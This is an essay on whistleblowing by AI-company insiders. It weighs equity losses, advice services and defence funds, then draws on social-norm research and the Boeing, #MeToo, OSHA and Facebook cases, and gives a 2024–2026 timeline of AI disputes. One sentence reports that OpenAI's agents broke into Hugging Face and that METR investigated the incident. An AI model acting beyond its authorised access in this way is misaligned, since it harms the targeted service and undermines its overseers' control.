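An AI worker's largest loss may be equity, which is not among the expenses that AIWI lists. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million when he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement in 2024. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for OpenAI's retreat, so publicity protected his money where the law offered little help. In September 2026, *Scoop* reported that Jacob Coxon had given up his equity to leave Anthropic (Mills, 2026). A private fund would need about $20 million to cover ten losses as large as the one Kokotajlo risked.

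Advice is far cheaper, and an insider who is still unsure may need it more. Ganz and Koch describe AIWI's Third Opinion service as a way to consult independent experts anonymously without revealing confidential information. The engineer who noticed the missing test could ask in general terms whether a sound safety report might leave out such a result. The expert could not examine the test, so the answer might be inconclusive. If the engineer needs to discuss details, AIWI suggests that a lawyer bring in a technical expert, so that legal privilege covers the conversation.

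Protect's *Impact Report 2025* (2026) describes a broader British model, a free, confidential advice line for workers in every sector, from casual staff to chief executives. Of the callers who gave details, 44 per cent earned well below the median income. A service designed only for well-paid researchers could miss the contractors who label data or guard the buildings. These workers may also notice dangers, and may have far less to live on if they lose their jobs.

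Whistleblowers may find help with work more easily in AI than they did in the rocket industry. AIWI mentions William Saunders, who left OpenAI, signed the "right to warn" letter, testified to the Senate and now works at Anthropic, and Shane Jones, who publicly criticised the safety of a Microsoft image generator and still works at the company. AIWI chose these cases to show that speaking up can achieve something, so their outcomes are probably better than average, but they show that some AI companies will employ a known critic.

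### Who chooses whose warnings count?

A well-known whistleblower attracts lawyers, donors and invitations to speak. Someone whose confidential report leads a regulator to fix the problem quietly may receive nothing, even if her report was more accurate and did more good. If honours go mainly to people who appear in the news, they reward public disclosure more than safer ways of reporting.

The IEEE's award, now named after Carl Barus, shows how to avoid honouring fame over accuracy. According to IEEE SSIT's *Barus Award & Recipients*, when Barus chaired the awards committee in the late 1980s, he collected internal reports, memos and letters about each candidate and interviewed people who knew the case, so that the society could be confident in its choice. Such checks take time, and the society made only 12 awards between 1978 and 2018. To help find little-known candidates, the Future of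 Life Institute pays $3,000 to anyone who nominates a winner of its own award.

People who award an honour can check a case carefully because they can wait until the facts are clear. A defence fund has to decide before anyone knows whether the whistleblower is right, so it should ask only whether she has reasonable grounds for her concern.

Even under that standard, someone has to decide which whistleblowers to support. The three organisations in AIWI's guide can accept or reject any case and set the size of each grant. A donor who fears that AI will escape human control might support the engineer with the missing test but not a colleague who reports that the same model gives dangerous medical advice.

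Donors may also have a financial interest in the outcome. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of philanthropy for AI safety depends on AI companies selling shares to the public. Some of the money for whistleblowers could therefore come from people who would lose money if a warning about their own company proved true. These donors might never interfere, but an insider at that company would have good reason to wonder whether they would.

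Donors could reduce the conflict by giving the money before any case arises and leaving the decisions to a panel they can't dismiss. The panel could publish its criteria and the number of applications it rejects, without naming anyone. Several funds with different donors would also help, because an engineer turned away by one could apply to another.

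## How do well-known cases affect what later insiders do?

An insider deciding whether to report has usually heard what happened to someone else who did. She may know that an engineer at a rival company lost his job over a similar warning, or that a former colleague spoke up and got a policy changed. A well-known case can therefore make many other people more or less willing to report.

### How one report can lead to another

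In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that most members of a group prefer to follow on the condition that they believe enough others follow it, and that enough others think they should follow it and may disapprove if they don't. Someone who would report a danger whatever her colleagues did or thought is acting on a moral conviction rather than a social norm.

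The group consists of the people whose conduct and opinions matter to her. For an AI safety researcher, these are probably her colleagues and her friends at other AI companies, more than the general public. A well-known case could influence her in four ways:

- It shows her what punishment to expect.
- It shows her whether other people approve of those who report.
- It leads companies to change their contracts or reporting channels.
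- It leads legislators to change the law.

Seeing a whistleblower punished discourages others from reporting, while approval and better rules encourage them. The same case can have both effects. For example, anyone who knows that Roger Boisjoly received awards for speaking about *Challenger* probably also knows that he fell ill and lost his career in the space industry.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model helps explain why the effect of a single case is so hard to predict. Suppose ten engineers know of the same danger. One will speak up alone, another will speak up once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to the most cautious, who waits for nine. The boldest engineer's report sets off the next, and eventually all ten report. If the engineer who was waiting for one colleague decides to wait for two, nobody follows the boldest engineer, so a small change in one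 person cuts the number of reports from ten to one. If the company then punishes somebody and each engineer waits for one more colleague than before, nobody will report.

The model includes only reports that colleagues can see. If an engineer tells a regulator in confidence and the regulator quietly fixes the problem, her colleagues never learn of her success, so it can't encourage them to report. Insiders therefore learn mostly from public disclosures, which are often the most damaging kind. Agencies could partly correct this by publishing anonymous accounts of confidential reports that worked.

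### Boeing after the door-plug accident

On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. From that day until the end of May, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) received 126 whistleblower tips about Boeing, compared with 11 in all of 2023, according to Bloomberg News' *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024). The daily rate of tips was about 28 times that of 2023.

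Reports to Boeing's internal system, Speak Up, rose more than 500 per cent in the first quarter of 2024 from a year earlier, according to Fox Business' *Boeing's tip line submissions were up 500% on the year* (2024). Boeing did not publish the numbers behind that percentage, as Mentour Pilot's *Boeing* points out.

Changes other than the accident may also have led workers to report. At the request of the FAA's head, Michael Whitaker, Boeing's chief executive gave every employee the details of the agency's hotline. Boeing also promoted Speak Up more heavily. In his Senate testimony, *FAA Oversight of Boeing's Broken Safety Culture* (2024), Whitaker adds that the agency placed more inspectors in the factories of Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems, and that they spoke more with workers. A mechanic who had worried for years might have called the hotline in February only because he had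 just received the number.

Whitaker thought the increase could be a sign of a healthier culture, and said he would have been a little worried if there had been no increase. But in February a panel of experts had reported that many Boeing employees did not trust Speak Up to keep them anonymous. Malone, in *Most complaints against Boeing, FAA go nowhere, frustrating whistleblowers*, examined 728 complaints about aircraft safety that the FAA had received from across the industry since 2020. The agency dismissed nearly four in ten of them before the fact-finding stage and found a violation in 8.5 per cent of the total. Boeing's workers therefore had little evidence that the system would treat them well, even if they had become more confident that it would.

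Malone also describes one whistleblower inspiring another, which can't be seen in a count of tips. Josh Dean, who worked at Spirit, complained about wrongly drilled holes in a part of the 737 MAX. His example led Santiago Paredes, a former Spirit inspector, to give evidence anonymously in a shareholders' lawsuit. Dean died of a sudden infection on 30 April 2024, and Paredes went public in May. The evidence that Dean influenced Paredes is mainly Paredes' own account, but he should know why he came forward. Dean was also a friend he had worked with, so a stranger in the news may not have the same influence.

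Boeing workers heard discouraging news in the same months. John Barnett, who had spent seven years claiming that Boeing retaliated against him for reporting quality problems, died by suicide in March. His lawyer and a close friend thought the stress of the case had contributed. Barnett's and Dean's deaths then became the subject of conspiracy theories, which may have made reporting seem more dangerous than it was. Paredes says somebody at Spirit phoned his new employer to say it had "a mole". Spirit declined to answer questions about this. The FAA gave only a total for January to May, which doesn't show whether reports slowed after the deaths.

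### More danger, more attention or a new norm?

The number of reports depends on how many problems there are and on how willing people are to report them. Gauthier, in *The Impact of #MeToo on Sex Crimes*, explains the difficulty using crime figures, but the same equation applies to a factory:

reports = number of problems × share of problems that somebody reports

If a factory has 100 problems and workers report 2 per cent of them, the regulator receives two reports. It would receive six if the number of problems tripled, or if workers became three times as willing to report. If workers became twice as willing while the number of problems halved, it would still receive two, so the number of reports would not show the improvement.

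Greater willingness to report can come from a burst of attention or from a new norm. The two explanations lead to different predictions, which a regulator could check.

| Why reports rose | What else the regulator should see |
|---|---|
| More danger | Many reports concern recent faults, and routine inspections find more of them |
| More attention | The rise begins with a news story or a campaign and fades afterwards |
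| A new norm | The rise lasts, and workers say that their colleagues report problems and expect others to |

The published Boeing figures are inconclusive. Fortune (2024) reported in August that the FAA had 16 open enforcement cases against the company, half of them opened since the accident. That could mean manufacturing had got worse, or that inspectors were looking harder.

Gauthier addresses this by looking at delayed reports. The number of crimes committed before #MeToo spread in October 2017 is fixed, so if more victims report those crimes afterwards, victims must have become more willing to report. In New York, Los Angeles, Seattle and Cincinnati, delayed reports more than doubled between 2010 and 2020, rising especially sharply after #MeToo. Prompt reports rose far less, so Gauthier infers that the number of crimes fell. For example, if delayed reports had doubled and prompt reports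 had risen by half, the number of crimes would have fallen by a quarter, provided that willingness to report had grown equally among both kinds of victim.

The FAA could do something similar by counting how many of the 126 tips concerned faults that workers had known about before the accident. A large share would suggest that workers had become more willing to speak.

Levy and Mattsson (2024), in *The Effects of Social Movements*, measured the effect of #MeToo across 31 countries. They compared reports of sex crimes with reports of other crimes, before and after October 2017, in countries where the movement was strong and where it was weak. In an invented example, reports of sex crimes rise by 12 per cent in the strong countries and reports of other crimes rise by 1 per cent, a gap of 11 points. If the gap in the weak countries is 1 point, the estimated effect is 10 points. The comparison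 removes the effect of anything that raised all crime reports in a country, and of anything that raised reports of sex crimes everywhere.

Their actual estimate for the first six months was also 10 per cent. Reports of crimes committed before the movement rose too, which a change in the number of crimes cannot explain. In an updated version of the paper, Levy and Mattsson (2025) found that the effect lasted through the end of their data, 15 to 27 months after the movement began.

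Surveys suggest that people came to see sexual misconduct as more widespread and more serious. Levy and Mattsson found no evidence that victims faced less stigma or expected a better response from the authorities. In Bicchieri's terms, victims may have gained stronger reasons of their own to report, without much change in what they thought others expected of them. This is good evidence that publicity can have a lasting effect on a personal decision that may harm the person making it, but weaker evidence that it creates a norm.

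The study also can't separate the effect of the accusations against famous men from that of the thousands of personal stories ordinary people posted online. If the personal stories mattered more, one celebrated AI whistleblower might increase reporting less than a hundred engineers describing how they raised a concern. Victims also know that a crime has taken place, whereas an AI insider may only suspect a danger.

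### When a regulator publicises its cases

*The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) provides the closest evidence on workplace dangers. OSHA issued press releases only about companies whose safety penalties exceeded a certain amount. Heese and Leonelli used this rule to compare counties that had a press release with counties in the same state where OSHA had found a violation but not announced it.

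After a press release, tips about other workplaces in the same industry and county rose by about 15 per cent. That is less than one extra tip per press release over six months, or around 400 across the 554 releases in the study. The extra tips led to more inspections, and injury rates fell over the following two years. The effect on tips disappeared after about six months. The effect of #MeToo lasted much longer, perhaps because a movement that stays in the news is harder to forget than a single announcement.

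Tips rose only when news outlets covered the press release. The effect came mainly from releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme, and it was stronger when a whistleblower had prompted the original case. Workers reported more problems of the kind the release described, but not of other kinds. They seem to have learned what counted as a violation and that somebody would act on a report. The increase occurred mainly in states with high union membership, which suggests that publicity does little to encourage reports from workers who still fear retaliation.

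None of this shows how insiders respond to news of a whistleblower who suffered. Nobody appears to have measured how a publicised dismissal, or an award worth millions, affects insiders at other companies.

There is some evidence that public approval reduces fear. Sussek found that whistleblowing rose during Pride Month in American counties with weak legal protection for LGBTQ+ employees, compared with counties with strong protection. Respondents to an accompanying survey cited less concern about retaliation and public reaction. Public support may therefore partly make up for a weak law, though perhaps only while that support is visible.

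Approval from outside the workplace may not outweigh hostility within it. The University of Michigan's *Blowing the whistle on bad behavior takes more than guts* describes research in which employees were significantly less likely to report if they thought either their supervisor or their co-workers were unethical. In survey data from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, employees who believed their colleagues do not retaliate were 15 per cent more likely to report misconduct.

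What colleagues do also affects how well incentives work. *The Effect of Incentive Framing and Descriptive Norms on Internal Whistleblowing* (Chen, Nichol and Zhou, 2017) describes a laboratory experiment in which penalties for silence increased internal reporting more than rewards did when participants had stronger signs that other people reported. Zhou explains that a penalty makes reporting look like an obligation, while a reward suggests that it is outside a person's normal responsibilities. If so, visible examples of ordinary reporting could increase the effect of a duty to report more than the effect of a reward.

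Publicity can also change how companies behave. Whistleblower Network News' *Study Finds Immense Deterrence Effect from Tax Whistleblower Law* describes research in which a law deterred more tax avoidance when particular cases made the news. If a famous case deterred unsafe practices in the same way, insiders might eventually make fewer reports because they would have less to report.

### From one refusal to a Senate bill

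No comparable figures exist for AI companies, so the evidence is a sequence of events. The table shows how strong the evidence is that an earlier case led to each event.

| Date | Event | Link to an earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo leaves OpenAI and refuses to sign its non-disparagement agreement | None known |
| May 2024 | The press reveals the agreements and OpenAI abandons them | Well documented |
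| June 2024 | Thirteen insiders publish the "right to warn" letter | Well documented |
| Late 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI publish new commitments on raising concerns | Partly documented |
| May 2025 | Senator Chuck Grassley introduces the AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Partly documented |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Mostly inferred |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | None known |
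| October 2026 | The press reports that OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers | None known |

Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, said he left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. On 17 May the news site Vox revealed the agreements and described his refusal to sign, which he had expected to cost him his vested shares. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to take back equity. Within a week, OpenAI had backed down. The publicity almost certainly caused the reversal, given its speed and the company's own statements.

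Kokotajlo refused to sign and kept his shares, but only because a journalist published the story and the company cared about the embarrassment. Later insiders could conclude from his case that refusing is less costly than it looks. An employee of a less famous company, however, might also refuse and lose their shares.

The "right to warn" letter appeared on 4 June. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

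Kokotajlo's signature and the demand about agreements connect the letter directly to his case. It is less clear whether he persuaded anyone to sign who would otherwise have stayed silent, since several signatories had already left OpenAI with worries of their own. All four who still worked there signed anonymously. His case had apparently changed their expectations about approval more than about punishment. They evidently thought some colleagues and outsiders would approve, but they were not confident enough about their employer's reaction to give their names.

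A year of publicity about the scandal changed OpenAI's rules more than those of most of its competitors. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in late 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only one of seven major developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and noted that it had done so after the reports about its exit agreements. Anthropic also changed its rules. In July 2024 one of its founders admitted that some of its earlier agreements contained non-disparagement clauses, which the OpenAI scandal had probably prompted people to look for at other companies. That October, Anthropic wrote into its safety policy that it would not use such clauses to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

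Publishing a whistleblowing policy does not guarantee that staff will use it. The American Accounting Association describes an experiment in which explicit promises of protection from retaliation discouraged whistleblowing. The promises may have reminded people of a threat they had not been thinking about. Workers may learn more from seeing a colleague keep her job after raising a concern.

Grassley's bill is clearly connected to the agreements. Whistleblowers complained to the SEC about them in July 2024, and in August Grassley wrote to Altman to ask about them. He introduced the bill in May 2025. The case gave him a vivid example, though he had championed whistleblower laws for decades and might have proposed something similar anyway.

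The letter probably wasn't the source of SB 53's whistleblower clause, because an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, already included whistleblower protections when the state senate passed it on 21 May 2024, two weeks before the letter. The governor vetoed SB 1047, but SB 53 adopted some of its ideas. The letter may have helped to preserve the clause.

The well-documented effects in this sequence all concern an insider's freedom to speak. There is much less evidence that any of these events led a company to fix a danger or gave a regulator a warning it would not otherwise have received.

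### The resignation and dismissals of 2026

On 8 September 2026 Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He said their safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also said that private companies should not decide on their own to develop such systems.

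The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

Hubinger's reply could matter more than Coxon's resignation to a colleague wondering whether she may criticise the company. Coxon gave up his equity and left, so his case shows that speaking out can be expensive. Hubinger showed that a senior employee could say something similar while doing his job. But he stayed, as did most of the people who share his fears. Stanciuc thinks they stay because they believe a less careful competitor would take over if they stopped. Insiders may therefore learn that it is normal to voice worries and keep working, which is different from a norm of reporting specific dangers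 to someone who can act on them.

Three weeks later OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni became public. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported the company's first explanation on 1 October. The three replied in an open letter on 8 October. The next day OpenAI said that it had acted on the findings of an investigation and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

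Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives the researchers' account. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

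Nothing in these accounts suggests that Coxon's resignation inspired the three researchers. METR published its report on the break-in in late August, so if the dispute was about that investigation, much of the communication probably happened before he resigned.

How the dismissals affected other employees is also uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the letter says that communications about the dismissals have made former colleagues "afraid to speak". The three researchers know those colleagues but are in a dispute with the company. Nobody has published a survey of its staff or a count of concerns raised before and after the dismissals.

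The fear is plausible even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. The company has not said publicly which information the three researchers mishandled or how. Staff who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it while still talking to METR, so their safest course is to say less to every outsider, including evaluators their employer has invited in. OpenAI could reduce that risk without revealing secrets by describing in general terms what staff may share and with whom.

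### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook provide a longer record for comparison. Haugen, a product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving the company in May 2021. The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on them that September, including one about the company's research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. She revealed her identity on television on 3 October and testified to the Senate two days later.

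Her case made reporting look unusually easy to survive. She had already left the company, had lawyers from the non-profit Whistleblower Aid, and told the *New York Times* that she had enough money because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time. An insider with a mortgage and no savings would be unwise to expect the same outcome.

Others at the company came forward later. On the day Haugen testified, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned as a consultant, emailed Mark Zuckerberg about harm to teenagers on Instagram. He testified to the Senate in November 2023. The timing of his email suggests that Haugen influenced him, but he had been collecting evidence well before she became famous. In 2025 a group of current and former employees gave Congress documents about children's safety in virtual reality, with help from Whistleblower Aid. The same organisation had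 represented Haugen, so later insiders could use her lawyers, but this does not show that her example persuaded them to report.

Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who represented the AI "right to warn" signatories without charge, had earlier advised Haugen. Later insiders may learn more from experienced lawyers and support groups than from the fame of earlier cases, because these advisers can tell a frightened insider what happened to the last one and how to avoid the same mistakes.

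Haugen's effect on the law is harder to establish. She testified to British and European legislators, who later passed major laws on online platforms. Both laws were in draft before she went public, so she did not start them, though she may have strengthened them or sped them up.

After Haugen's disclosures, Facebook restricted access to some internal discussions about safety to prevent leaks, the *New York Times* reported in October 2021. Citing documents given to Congress, the *Washington Post* reported in 2025 that about six weeks after the disclosures, the company had also changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects such as children. Its lawyers suggested that researchers either involve them, so that legal privilege would cover the work, or describe their findings more vaguely. The company denies suppressing research.

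An AI company could react to a leaked safety test in the same way. The engineer who noticed a missing result could ask about it only because somebody had run the test, recorded the result and let her see it. If managers respond to one disclosure by limiting who can read test results, the next engineer who is willing to report a problem may not see the evidence of it.
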